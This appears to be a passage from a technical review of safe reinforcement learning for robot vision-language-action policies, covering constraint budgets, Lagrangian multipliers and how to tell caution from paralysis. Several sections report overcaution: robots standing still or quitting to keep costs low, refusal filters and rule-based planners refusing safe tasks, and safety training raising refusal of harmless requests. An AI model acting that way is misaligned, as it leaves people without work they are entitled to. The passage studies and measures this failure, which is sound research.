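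Where binary labels lowered success, the robot still succeeded more often than it would have by following the graded-label policy in some episodes and standing still in the rest, at the same cost. For the wheeled robot, using the graded-label policy in 41 percent of episodes would match the binary-label policy's cost of 2.80, but with a success rate of only 22 percent, compared with 31 percent for the binary-label policy. On the arm task, the same comparison gives 15 percent against 25 percent for the binary-label policy.

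### Stopping when a task is impossible

Zhang and colleagues tested SafeVLA on tasks with novel goals and unfamiliar instructions that no policy could complete. The average cost was 71.68 for FLaRe, the reward-only baseline, 14.63 for the imitation-trained policy, and 2.20 for SafeVLA. SafeVLA tended to explore cautiously for a while, then often stopped moving much or touching things, which the researchers call safe-by-default behaviour.

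Their interpretation is reasonable, because if a robot can't do what someone asked, stopping is better than driving into furniture for the rest of the episode. SafeVLA's cost was also close to its average of 1.85 on ordinary navigation tasks, while FLaRe's was almost six times its ordinary cost.

A robot that stops moving will have a low cost whether or not it moved safely before stopping. If SafeVLA had added cost at FLaRe's average rate per step, it would have reached 2.20 after 3 percent as many steps, or 18 out of 600. It probably explored for longer than that, which suggests that it also moved more safely. The comparison is rough because FLaRe may have accumulated most of its cost late in the episode, after wedging itself into a corner. Stopping FLaRe after a fixed number of steps would show how much of the gap comes from stopping alone.

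Nor can a test made up entirely of impossible tasks show whether a robot gives up too soon. The robot has to decide when to stop without knowing whether the task is impossible or merely hard. SafeVLA's results on the ordinary tasks are reassuring here, since it completed at least as many as FLaRe on average. A more direct test would mix impossible tasks with difficult ones that have a known solution, and record how often the robot stops on each. (Stopping because a task is forbidden is a separate matter.)

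### Step counts as a sign of hesitation

A robot that dithers takes longer, so average episode length can reveal a problem that success and cost miss. *SafeDojo* reports step counts for its SafeLIBERO tests. On the long tasks, in which the arm places two objects, the results were:

| Method | Level I: steps | Level I: task success | Level II: steps | Level II: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
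| OpenVLA-OFT (starting policy) | 465 | 45.0% | 506 | 26.5% |
| PPO (reward only) | 461 | 49.0% | 507 | 24.5% |
| SafeVLA (constraint) | 525 | 38.0% | 554 | 23.0% |
| SafeDojo (constraint) | 470 | 45.0% | 504 | 29.5% |

SafeVLA took 60 more steps than its starting policy at Level I and 48 more at Level II, and succeeded less often at both. If each figure comes from 200 episodes, the 7-point drop in success at Level I is only about 1.4 standard errors. The increase in steps is more convincing because it is large and appears at both levels.

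These averages include failed episodes, which usually run until time is up, so a robot can have a higher average step count just because it fails more often. If failures lasted 600 steps, for example, the starting policy's successes at Level I would have averaged 301 steps and SafeVLA's 403. More frequent failure would then account for 21 of the 60 extra steps, and slower successes for the other 39. The slower successes could be due to hesitation or to sensible detours around the obstacle, and it is impossible to tell which from step counts alone.

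On the four Level I tasks that vary the bowl's starting position, SafeVLA's average fell from 263 to 237 steps while success rose from 29.5 to 41 percent. SafeDojo's policy, also trained with a constraint, took about as many steps on the long tasks as the starting policy. SafeVLA's extra steps therefore seem to come from the combination of its training and the long tasks, rather than from constraints alone.

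### Measures that separate caution from paralysis

Hesitation lengthens episodes and giving up shortens them, so a policy that does both can have an ordinary average. It is more informative to report length separately for successes and failures, and to record what the robot was doing:

| Behaviour | Typical episode length | Measure that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful detour | Somewhat longer, often ending in success | Distance travelled in successful episodes |
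| Pacing | Up to the time limit | Repeated visits to the same few positions |
| Standing still | Up to the time limit | Share of steps without movement |
| Quitting early | Shorter | Share of episodes that the robot ends without success |

Mani and colleagues measured pacing by counting how often the agent visited each square. The counts showed that it was alternating between two or three squares.

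Safe success is the most useful single check, because stopping can lower constraint cost and violations but can never turn a failure into a safe success. If a robot's safe success rate rises, it must have found a safe way to complete more of its tasks.

This also suggests a simple baseline, a robot that gives up at its first violation. It keeps all the safe successes of the original policy, and its cost can't go much above 1 per episode. In Nguyen and colleagues' fetching test with disturbed movements, such a robot would have had a safe success rate of 28.6 percent, compared with 23.1 percent for RCD, which had an average cost of 1.98. If only safe completions matter, RCD did worse than the baseline on both measures. RCD would still look better to someone who accepts occasional violations, because it completed 37.8 percent of tasks in total.

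SafeVLA passes the same check on SafeLIBERO as a whole. Its safe success at Level I was 6 points higher than its starting policy's, so it did more than avoid harm by stopping. But on the long tasks its safe success was 3 points lower, so stopping the starting policy at its first contact with an obstacle would have worked at least as well as the safety training.

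## Avoidance of whole classes of objects

A robot can be over-cautious about particular objects while working normally with everything else. For example, a household robot penalised in training for handing knives to children may learn only to avoid doing that, or it may learn to avoid knives altogether, in which case it can no longer load them into a dishwasher. If it recognises knives by their appearance, it may also avoid letter openers and metal spatulas. Its average success rate would hardly change, because few household tasks involve a knife.

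It is easy to explain how training could make a policy avoid a whole class of objects, but much less certain that this happens in VLA policies, because the main experiments don't test the hazardous object separately in safe tasks.

### A measure of avoidance

A low success rate on knife tasks is not enough to show avoidance, since knives are thin and hard to grasp. A better measure compares the change in success on safe knife tasks with the change on matched tasks that need the same movements but a different object:

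$$A=(K_0-K_1)-(M_0-M_1)$$

Here $K$ is the success rate on safe tasks with the knife, $M$ is the success rate on the matched tasks, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after safety training. If success falls from 80 to 50 percent with knives and from 82 to 76 percent with ladles, $A$ is 30 minus 6, or 24 points. Of the 30-point loss with knives, 6 points are general and 24 are specific to knives.

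The two objects should be similar in size and weight, and about equally common in the demonstrations. But if the matched object looks too much like a knife, the robot may avoid it as well, which makes $A$ too small. Testing a letter opener and a wooden spoon alongside the knife would show how far the avoidance spreads.

This measure needs a lot of data because it combines four success rates. With rates near 80 percent, detecting a 10-point effect by the usual standards takes about 500 episodes for each rate, or 2,000 in total.

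Recording whether the robot approaches the object also helps distinguish a robot that has stopped attempting knife tasks from one that reaches for the knife and drops it. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempt when the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object.

### A cost on every contact

SafeVLA assigns a safety cost to touching dangerous equipment, such as a gas canister or a handsaw, which amounts to a ban on touching the whole category. The cost applies regardless of the instruction, so putting a handsaw away incurs the same safety cost as knocking it off a bench. A policy that avoids all such objects is therefore following the rule, and it is over-conservative only if the designer intended a narrower one.

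However, the published costs don't show that SafeVLA learned the ban. Its average cost from dangerous equipment was 0.065 per episode, compared with 0.218 for the imitation-trained policy and 0.020 for FLaRe, the reward-only baseline. If these averages come from 200 episodes, SafeVLA had 13 violating steps and FLaRe had 4, so a single long contact could explain the difference. Contact with dangerous equipment made up less than 2 percent of the imitation-trained policy's total cost, so training probably included few examples of it.

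Zhang and colleagues also scored the policies on a rule not used in training, against improper contact with electrical appliances such as printers and microwaves. The average cost was 0.351 for FLaRe and 0.015 for SafeVLA. This is weak evidence that avoidance spreads to similar objects, because the five rules used in training already covered 99.5 percent of these events. The cost of collisions with doors was also 96 percent lower for SafeVLA, the same reduction as for appliances, so the simplest explanation is that SafeVLA bumps into everything less.

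A cost can instead depend on what the robot does with the object. Chen and colleagues detect when a robot is about to cause harm by checking whether the gripper or the object has entered a critical region, such as the space around a power socket or within a baby's reach. They use these checks only for evaluation, but a CMDP cost could take the same form. The robot would then incur a cost for moving a fork to a socket but not for moving it to a drawer. The check needs accurate positions for both the object and the hazard, which are easy to get from a simulator but harder to get from a camera.

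### Objects that appear only in penalised episodes

Even a carefully written cost can teach avoidance if the training tasks are too narrow. Suppose the training data cover three of these four cases:

| | Give to a child | Put in a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Knife | Penalised | Not in the training data |
| Spoon | Not penalised | Not penalised |

The rules "leave knives alone" and "don't give knives to children" fit these data equally well. The broader rule may be easier to learn, since the robot only has to recognise the knife. Only practice in using knives safely, which is the case missing from the table, can show the robot that the broader rule is wrong.

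An experiment with a prohibited task shows how far a learned response can spread without such practice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, trained OpenVLA-OFT to hold its arm still during one prohibited task. They relabelled demonstrations of that task so that the correct arm movement at every step was none, and kept the gripper's command unchanged so that the robot would not drop what it was holding. They then compared training on these examples alone with training that also included normal demonstrations of the other nine tasks in the same group:

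| Task group | Permitted-task success before | After, prohibited task only | After, with permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.2% | 0% | 96.9% |
| LIBERO-Object | 94.2% | 0% | 93.1% |

Without the permitted tasks in training, the policy's success fell to zero on all other tasks, including those with different objects, so it was not avoiding a particular object. This shows that the policy needed other examples to learn to limit its new response to the prohibited instruction.

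Comparing the two groups gives a rough check of whether the policy came to avoid an object. In every LIBERO-Spatial task, the robot moves the same kind of bowl to a plate, so the permitted tasks share an object with the prohibited one. In LIBERO-Object, the robot moves a different object in each task. With permitted tasks in the training data, success fell by 2.3 points in LIBERO-Spatial and 1.1 points in LIBERO-Object. The difference of 1.2 points has a standard error of about 2 points, assuming 360 episodes per rate, so there is no sign that the policy came to avoid bowls.

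That result is encouraging, but Liu and colleagues tested the policy on the same nine tasks it was trained on, so it might do less well on a new task with the bowl. They also used only simulation and one training seed. *Suppression sticks, locality is fragile* (Wang and colleagues, 2026), which they also cite, compares target tasks with control tasks after a different kind of edit to VLA policies. This is close to the matched comparison described above.

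### Refusal training in HazardArena

*HazardArena* contains 51 scenarios covering electrical, fire, chemical, food, privacy, property and personal hazards. Each has safe and unsafe versions that need similar movements in the same setting. In one pair, the safe task is to put a power bank on a tray, and the unsafe task is to put it on a cooktop. Because the movements are so similar, a robot that completes only the safe version is probably responding to the danger, whereas in an unpaired test it might fail the unsafe task because it lacks the skill.

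Chen and colleagues first trained four VLA policies on safe demonstrations only, using ten of the pairs. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones. By the end of training, $\pi_0$ completed 36 percent of the safe tasks and 33 percent of the unsafe ones.

The researchers then retrained two of the policies with an equal number of refusal examples. In these, the robot receives an unsafe instruction, moves towards the work area, and returns to its resting position before it can do harm. The average results in simulation were:

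| Policy | Training data | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Safe only | 25% | 22% |
| VLA-Adapter | With refusals | 26% | 1% |
| $\pi_0$ | Safe only | 36% | 33% |
| $\pi_0$ | With refusals | 36% | 4% |

Average success on the safe tasks did not fall. A policy could still be avoiding one object, however, because a 1-point gain on each of nine pairs would offset a 9-point loss on the tenth.

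The remaining unsafe completions were concentrated in pairs whose safe and unsafe versions look alike, such as handing something to a baby. The policies reliably refused more obvious hazards, such as inserting an object into a power outlet. Chen and colleagues conclude that refusal training can teach surface patterns. A policy that relies on these patterns could also refuse safe tasks that share them, but this experiment found only the opposite error, completing unsafe tasks.

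They repeated the comparison with $\pi_0$ on a physical Franka arm, using harmless substitutes such as a soft mannequin for the baby and a disconnected power strip:

| Task family | Safe: before | Safe: after | Unsafe: before | Unsafe: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand Baby | 89% | 83% | 82% | 0% |
| Insert Outlet | 33% | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discard Cigarette | 37% | 55% | 33% | 0% |
| Mix Cleaners | 29% | 31% | 17% | 1% |
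| Discard Valuables | 42% | 35% | 41% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 47.4% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

Refusal training almost eliminated unsafe completions in every family. Safe success fell in two families, by 6 points in Hand Baby and 7 points in Discard Valuables. Each family has two safe instructions with 100 trials each, so each safe success rate probably comes from 200 trials. If so, the standard errors of the two losses are about 3.5 and 4.9 points, so either loss could be due to chance.

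The rise in average safe success comes entirely from Discard Cigarette. Without that family, the average across the other families falls from 48.3 to 45.5 percent, a loss that could also be due to chance. The 18-point gain in Discard Cigarette is too large to be explained by chance variation between trials, and there is no obvious reason why refusal examples would cause it. If two training runs can differ by that much for unrelated reasons, the 6- and 7-point losses are even weaker evidence of avoidance.

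Only some of the pairs can reveal avoidance. In the power bank example, the hazardous object appears in both versions, so a fall in safe success could mean that the robot has started to avoid power banks. For handing things to a baby, the paper's example is a toy in the safe case and a knife in the unsafe one. A robot that had stopped handling knives would still pass the safe test, which involves only toys. Similarly, a robot that refused to touch wallets could still put rubbish in a bin.

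If the losses in Hand Baby and Discard Valuables are real, they may mean that refusal spread to tasks involving the baby or the bin, not that the robot avoids knives or wallets. Testing whether the robot avoids knives would require measuring success on a safe knife task, such as putting a knife in a drawer, before and after refusal training.

These VLA studies vary in how much they report by object. Zhang and colleagues give success rates by task, scene type and disturbance type, but not by object class. Liu and colleagues average over the permitted tasks in their main results. Chen and colleagues break down safe success after refusal training in their physical trials, but only by task family. Three studies are too few to show how common reporting by object class is in robotics.

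### Costs learned from appearance

A designer can train a model to predict constraint violations from labelled examples, instead of writing a rule. The model's predictions may depend more on what an object looks like than on what the robot is doing with it.

A hypothetical cost model with two inputs shows how a robot can learn to avoid a whole class of objects. The input $x_1$ is 1 when the robot is holding a long metal object and 0 otherwise, and $x_2$ is 1 when a person is close by and 0 otherwise. The predicted cost of a step is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The only hazardous example in the training data is a knife held near a person, with a cost of 1. Any two weights that sum to 1 fit this example, and gradient descent starting from zero sets both to 0.5. Carrying a metal ladle through an empty kitchen then costs 0.5 per step, or 10 over 20 steps. With a budget of 2, the robot would learn to avoid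 ladles.

Adding the ladle as a harmless example moves all the weight to the other input, so holding a wooden spoon near a person now has a cost of 1. If the designer adds the spoon as a harmless example too, no pair of weights fits all the data, because only the combination of the two inputs is dangerous. A neural network can represent combinations, but it still needs examples in which the object and the context vary separately.

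This route to avoidance is plausible for robot policies but unconfirmed. ShieldVLA's safety critic, for instance, learns from ratings of nearby obstacles and free space, which are unlikely to teach the policy to avoid knives in particular.

There is more direct evidence on filters that assess objects in context. Chen and colleagues put a vision-language model between a trained policy and the robot. It receives the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned action, and returns a decision to allow or refuse. If it refuses, the robot holds still. With the larger of two models, the rates by type of hazard were:

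| Hazard | Unsafe scenes refused | Safe scenes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Personal | 93% | 22% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

The filter refused a third of the safe scenes related to fire. If those refusals were unrelated to whether the robot would have succeeded, a policy that completes 30 percent of such tasks would complete 20 percent with the filter. The filter accepted every instruction in the property scenes, including one to throw away valuables. The table groups scenes by hazard, not by object, so it cannot show whether the sight of a particular object caused the false alarms.

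The filter refused 25 percent of safe scenes when the model was given only the text, and 13.8 percent when the same model was also given an image of the scene. But the share of unsafe scenes it refused also fell, from 91.6 to 83.3 percent. Much of the improvement therefore came from refusing fewer scenes overall, and only a small part from distinguishing safe scenes from unsafe ones better.

### Planners that refuse in words

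Some robots use a separate planner, usually a language or vision-language model, to turn an instruction into steps for the policy to carry out. The planner can refuse a knife task that the policy could do safely, or the policy can avoid the knife after the planner has approved the task. A developer can often change a planner's refusals by editing its written instructions, but a policy that avoids knives needs new training.

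Written rules can ban whole classes of objects. Google DeepMind's AutoRT system, announced in January 2024, gave its planner a "robot constitution" with rules against tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. A planner that follows such a rule will by design reject even safe tasks involving knives. That may be sensible for robots collecting data in an office, but it would be a serious limitation in a kitchen.

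Planners can also refuse too rarely. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel et al., 2026) tested vision-language models on 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. The instructions are harmless but impossible, unclear or based on a mistake, such as a request for a rubber duck when there is none in the scene. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked for clarification in 39.0 percent of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model designed for robots, did so in 16.5 percent.

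In a test on 1,000 of these instructions, adding an explicit policy and examples to the prompt raised the robotics model's abstention rate from 18.2 to 93.6 percent. But the model should abstain on every instruction in the benchmark, so the test didn't measure how many reasonable requests it would refuse with the same prompt.

*Refusals That Bend* (2026) found that a planner with a constitution usually kept refusing when the hazard was visible in the instruction or scene, but often stopped refusing when the danger came only from carrying out the task in that scene. A planner that relies on visible danger might also refuse safe tasks such as putting a knife away, but the experiment measured the opposite error, in which refusals turned into unsafe plans.

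Studies of vision-language models outside robotics have directly measured how often models refuse harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that after safety training, the refusal rate was 5.3 percent or lower on harmless requests similar to the training data. On MOSSBench, a set of harmless questions about images, the rate rose from 15.3 to 24.7 percent. The paper also cites results from Rong and colleagues, in which two other kinds of safety training raised the MOSSBench refusal rate from 21.0 percent to 64.0 and 95.0 percent.

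These models answer questions and don't move a robot, so the rates don't apply to VLA policies. But the results show that a test on familiar requests can miss most unnecessary refusals. The policies had also practised the safe tasks in *HazardArena* and the permitted tasks in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, so those tests could likewise miss unnecessary refusals on unfamiliar tasks.

A planner can sometimes avoid an unnecessary refusal by asking a question, such as who the knife is for. *CATWAY* (2026) proposes a method for deciding whether to carry out an instruction, ask about it or reject it. The paper notes that a recent benchmark of embodied agents counts asking and refusing as the same outcome. Under that scoring, a robot that asks one question and then puts the knife away gets the same result as a robot that refuses to touch it.

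## Budgets that cannot be met and tasks that conflict with safety

SafeVLA bans touching dangerous equipment, so even a perfect robot can't put a handsaw away without a violation. A results table would show this as low task success or as constraint violations above the budget. The same figures could come from a budget too tight for any policy, weak brakes, a badly placed camera, or failed training. Each problem needs a different remedy, and relaxing the budget is often the wrong one.

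### Four explanations and how to test for them

| Situation | Example | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| No policy can do the task within the budget | A tray is wider than the corridor, and touching the wall is a violation | The task, the surroundings or the budget |
| Some policy could, but not with this robot or model | No camera shows the corners of the tray | The hardware or the network |
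| This model could, but training never finds the policy | Early penalties taught the robot to stay still | The training |
| The constraint forbids what the task requires | The robot must press a part into place, and every contact counts as a collision | The definition of cost |

No policy can press the part into place without contact either. That case is different because the contact does no harm, so the cost function is wrong.

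The test for a forbidden task is the easiest to run. A person guides the robot through the task in a way that everyone involved accepts as safe, and the designer applies the cost function to the recording. If the recorded run's cost exceeds the budget, the cost function needs correcting. This test might show why every successful episode of the drawer-to-counter task in the SafeVLA-Bench audit broke a limit.

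The designer can test whether any policy can meet the budget by running a planner with advantages such as exact object positions from the simulator and hours of computing time. If the planner completes the test tasks within the budget on average, the budget is feasible. If it fails, the budget may still be feasible, and proving otherwise requires an argument from physics or geometry.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) uses emergency braking as an example. A vehicle moving at speed $v$ that can slow by at most $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. With the paper's maximum of 5 m/s², a vehicle moving at 10 m/s needs 10 m, so it cannot stop for an obstacle 8 m ahead. Brakes capable of 8 m/s² would stop it in 6.25 m, so the limitation is this vehicle's braking. If the obstacle were 3 m ahead, no ordinary car could stop in time.

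If the planner succeeds, the designer can train the robot's own network to imitate the planner's safe runs. If the network then meets the budget on new tasks, it was capable of doing so and the original training failed. If it doesn't, adding a camera or enlarging the network may show what was missing. A failure is less conclusive, because imitation can also fail for reasons unrelated to the robot's sensors or the size of its network.

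*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a policy may not match the expert even when the constraint inferred from the expert's behaviour is correct. It attributes this to Lagrangian training being sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and the learning rate.

### Why the multiplier grows without limit

The feasible set of a CMDP contains every policy whose expected cost is within the budget $b$, so it is empty if $b<c_{\min}$, where $c_{\min}$ is the lowest expected cost of any policy. In the Lagrangian form, a policy's score is the lowest value of $J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-b)$ over all $\lambda\ge 0$. A policy over budget scores minus infinity, because increasing $\lambda$ lowers this value without limit. If every policy is over budget, the score cannot rank a policy that causes a light touch above one that causes a crash. *Resilient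 Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) also assigns an infeasible problem a value of minus infinity.

In training, the multiplier is finite at any moment but never stops growing. The cost exceeds the budget by at least $c_{\min}-b$ at every update, so after $k$ updates with step size $\alpha$,

$$\lambda_k\;\ge\;\lambda_0+\alpha k\,(c_{\min}-b)$$

Suppose the budget is 1, the lowest possible cost is 1.5 and the step size is 0.01. The multiplier then rises by at least 0.005 per update and reaches 50 within 10,000 updates. If success earns a reward of 1, an error of 0.02 in the estimated cost at that point changes a policy's score as much as the difference between certain failure and certain success. Noise in the cost estimates can then affect policy updates more than the task reward does, and the robot may lose whatever skill it had.

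Slater's condition prevents this. It requires at least one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget. If a policy $\bar\pi$ is below the budget by a margin $m$, and $J_R^*$ is the highest return within the budget, the smallest multiplier that enforces the budget satisfies

$$\lambda^*\;\le\;\frac{J_R^*-J_R(\bar\pi)}{m}$$

This holds because $\bar\pi$ has a penalised score of at least $J_R(\bar\pi)+\lambda^* m$, and the best possible penalised score is $J_R^*$ when policies may randomise. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the multiplier is at most 2 for a margin of 0.5 and at most 100 for a margin of 0.01.

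A budget of zero never satisfies Slater's condition, because no policy has a negative cost. A finite multiplier may still be enough, but the update rule can only raise it, as Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO*. Every accidental violation during exploration therefore permanently raises the penalty. The starting value matters because a low one can permit unsafe behaviour, while a high one can make the robot over-cautious for the rest of training.

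### How standing still hides an infeasible budget

Most household robots incur no safety cost when they stand still, so standing still is within every budget. The feasible set is therefore never empty, and any positive budget satisfies Slater's condition. When the budget is too small for the task, the training log still shows a policy within its budget, and the only sign of trouble is that the robot doesn't do the task. In the earlier example with four behaviours, the best policy for a budget of 0.3 stayed within it by standing still in 40 percent of episodes.

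A useful definition of feasibility therefore has to include a minimum success rate. Let $c(q)$ be the lowest average cost of any policy with a success rate of at least $q$. A budget $b$ is infeasible at success rate $q$ if $b<c(q)$. In the same example, 60 percent success requires a budget of at least 0.5, and 86 percent requires at least 2.

A designer can estimate $c(q)$ by swapping the roles of reward and cost. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) sets a lower bound on reward and minimises cost subject to that bound. The multiplier $\lambda$ now applies to the reward, and it grows early in training because an untrained robot cannot do the task. This puts the emphasis on learning the task first. To keep the combined score from growing with $\lambda$, the method rebalances reward and cost, for instance with weights of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on reward and $1/(1+\lambda)$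 on cost, which always sum to 1.

If the robot reaches the required success at a cost of 6 when the budget was 2, the designer can see how far it exceeds the budget. Better training might still lower that cost, so 6 is only an upper bound on $c(q)$.

The rule for ending an episode can also hide infeasibility. In Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues end each episode at the first violation, so an episode has at most one violation and every policy meets an undiscounted budget of one or more violations per episode.

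### Tasks in which stopping is unsafe

Doing nothing is dangerous for a robot that is balancing or flying. The tests in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) include two such cases: a hopping robot that falls through a gap between two platforms unless it makes a recovery manoeuvre, and a simulated fixed-wing aircraft.

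In tasks like these, giving up does not lower the cost, so when the budget is infeasible, the cost stays too high and the multiplier keeps growing. This makes an infeasible budget easier to notice, provided the cost function still applies after the robot quits. If a robot carrying a pot of soup ends the episode and the pot then slips from its gripper, a cost function that stops when the episode ends records no harm.

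### Estimating which states are feasible

A robot may be able to meet a safety limit from most states but not from a few. Feasible Actor-Critic limits the expected future cost from each state separately and, like the method of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, learns a separate multiplier for each state. If every policy exceeds the limit from a state, its multiplier keeps growing, so the algorithm marks a state as infeasible when its multiplier passes a chosen threshold. A multiplier of zero means the limit has no effect in that state, and a moderate value means the robot is right at the limit.

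Ma, Guan and colleagues tested this on two Safety Gym navigation tasks in which at most 10 percent of steps could be dangerous. They compared it with several algorithms that limit only the average, including PPO with a single multiplier:

| Task and method | Return | Dangerous steps | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing buttons, Feasible Actor-Critic | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 of 100 |
| Pressing buttons, PPO | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 of 100 |
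| Reaching goals, Feasible Actor-Critic | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 of 100 |
| Reaching goals, PPO | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 of 100 |

On the goal task, PPO met the limit on average, but nearly half of its episodes exceeded it. With Feasible Actor-Critic, only 8 percent did, but the return was 32 percent lower. Its average rate of dangerous steps was also lower, so giving PPO a stricter average limit might also have removed many of the over-limit episodes.

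Together, two of the paper's theorems imply only that the optimal reward is the same whether the limit applies to every state or to the average. The first, which the lower return may seem to contradict, is that under certain assumptions, limiting every state leads to at least as much reward as limiting the average. The second is that if every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the limit in each of them also meets it on average, so the stricter rule can't have a higher optimum.

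In one test episode, moving blocks got in the robot's way and the multiplier rose above the threshold of 2. The robot turned and waited for the blocks to pass, and the multiplier fell again. An infeasible state can therefore be temporary, and waiting may be the right response.

However, the detector cannot distinguish an infeasible state from a training failure. The proof that the multiplier diverges assumes that every policy exceeds the limit, but the training update uses only the current policy's cost. If that policy never learns to steer around a block, the multiplier grows in the same way.

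So and colleagues rely on the fact that, if the robot and its surroundings behave deterministically, one safe run proves that safety is possible from that starting condition, while an unsafe run may only mean that the policy is weak. This matters especially in training against the worst case. If one of the conditions is a snowstorm at a speed that guarantees a skid, every policy fails there, so all policies have the same worst case and doing nothing counts as optimal.

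Their method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, keeps a list of conditions in which some policy has stayed safe. It trains a classifier on a mixture of this list and the current policy's results. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training data comes from the list, and both sources include a given condition equally often. If the condition is on the list and the current policy stays safe there with probability $p$, the classifier's ideal output is

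$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,p$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, the output is at least 0.9 even if the current policy always fails there. For an impossible condition, it is 0.

The classifier's ideal output is also 0 for a feasible condition that no policy has solved yet. For this reason, So and colleagues spend part of the training on conditions the classifier marks as infeasible. In the hopping task, about a third of the practice eventually went to the gap between the platforms, and the robot learned to recover from it. VDS, another method that chooses which starting conditions to practise, did not solve it.

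Across simulated tasks, they report over 50 percent more coverage of difficult conditions than the best existing method. The true feasible set is unknown, so they count a condition as feasible if any tested method stayed safe in it.

The method has a safety objective but no task. A household version would have to require runs that are both safe and successful, since otherwise a robot could make almost every condition feasible by standing still. Randomness also makes a single safe run weaker proof that a condition is feasible, because a policy that collides in 10 percent of attempts from the same position still produces a safe run nine times out of ten.

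### Ranking safety above the task

A designer can also rank safety strictly above the task. Training then minimizes cost first, and maximizes reward only among the policies with that minimum cost. CPO, the algorithm from the pen-turning experiment, applies a similar ranking whenever it is over budget, lowering cost as fast as it can without regard to reward.

Wagner and colleagues show how constrained policy optimization (CPO) can fail in a problem with two choices. The robot first chooses whether to give up or go on. If it goes on, it chooses between a safe action that earns a reward and an action that may cause harm. An untrained robot sometimes picks the harmful action, so CPO trains it to go on less often, and its chance of going on never rises above the starting value. If that value is 20 percent, the robot ends with at most a fifth of the available reward, although a perfectly safe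 policy could earn all of it.

Their alternative, SB-TRPO, is based on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. SB-TRPO estimates the lowest cost $c_k^*$ within reach of the next update, and maximises reward subject to

$$J_C(\pi)\;\le\;J_C(\pi_k)-\beta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k)-c_k^*\big)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current policy. If the current cost is 8, the lowest cost within reach is 6 and $\beta$ is 0.75, the new cost can be at most 6.5. This leaves the robot some freedom to keep going on to the second choice while it learns to pick the safe action there.

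Wagner and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version of their method approaches the lowest achievable cost, even if that cost is above zero. With $\beta$ below 1, it also approaches the highest reward among policies with that cost. The method has no multiplier that could diverge. But if standing still has zero cost and every useful action carries some risk, the idealised method still leads to a robot that does nothing.

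They compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods, all with a cost limit of zero. The table gives the average return, counting any episode with a violation as 0, and the share of episodes without a violation in brackets:

| Method | Car circling | Simple robot reaching goals | Car reaching goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 (99%) | 1.6 (68%) | 1.4 (66%) |
| PPO with a multiplier | 7.5 (86%) | 1.3 (47%) | 1.2 (45%) |
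| TRPO with a multiplier | 11 (81%) | 0.09 (79%) | 0.23 (75%) |
| CPO | 0.96 (99%) | −1.3 (86%) | −0.73 (82%) |

In the goal tasks, reward comes from moving towards the goal, so a robot that stood still should earn about zero with almost no violations. CPO did worse than that on both measures, which suggests that its training failed, not that the budget was impossible to meet. SB-TRPO got more done, but about a third of its episodes in the goal tasks contained a violation, and its average cost was 18 in both tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to infrequent cost signals and noisy estimates, and recommend adding a safeguard that operates while the robot runs.

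They also raised the other methods' limit from 0 to 15, but this did little to make up for weak training. On the easier tasks, the policies became significantly less safe without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly, but the policies became clearly less safe.

### Relaxing the budget at a price

Resilient constrained learning lets training exceed the stated budget by an amount $u$, but charges for the excess. With a quadratic charge, the problem becomes

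$$\max_{\pi,\;u\ge 0}\;J_R(\pi)-\frac{\kappa}{2}u^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le b+u$$

where the designer chooses the price $\kappa$. Training relaxes the budget until the charge for a little more, $\kappa u$, equals the reward gained from it, which is the multiplier $\lambda$. Ding and colleagues call this balance a resilient equilibrium. The best relaxation is therefore $u=\lambda/\kappa$, as *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) also derives for constraints on the layers of a neural network.

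In the four-behaviour example with a budget of 0.3, the success rate rises by 1.2 per unit of extra budget up to a budget of 0.5, and by only 0.173 per unit beyond that. With $\kappa=2$, training relaxes the budget to exactly 0.5, and success rises from 36 to 60 percent. With $\kappa=10$, training relaxes the budget only to 0.42, and success rises to 50 percent.

The charge also keeps the multiplier finite. Its update becomes

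$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\big(\hat J_C-b-\lambda/\kappa\big)\Big)$$

In the earlier case with a budget of 1 and a lowest possible cost of 1.5, setting $\kappa=4$ stops the multiplier at 2 once the policy reaches that cost. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes the relaxation as regularising the dual function, which is the function optimised to find the multiplier. The quadratic term has the same form as the one Yu and colleagues add to make the multiplier respond gradually.

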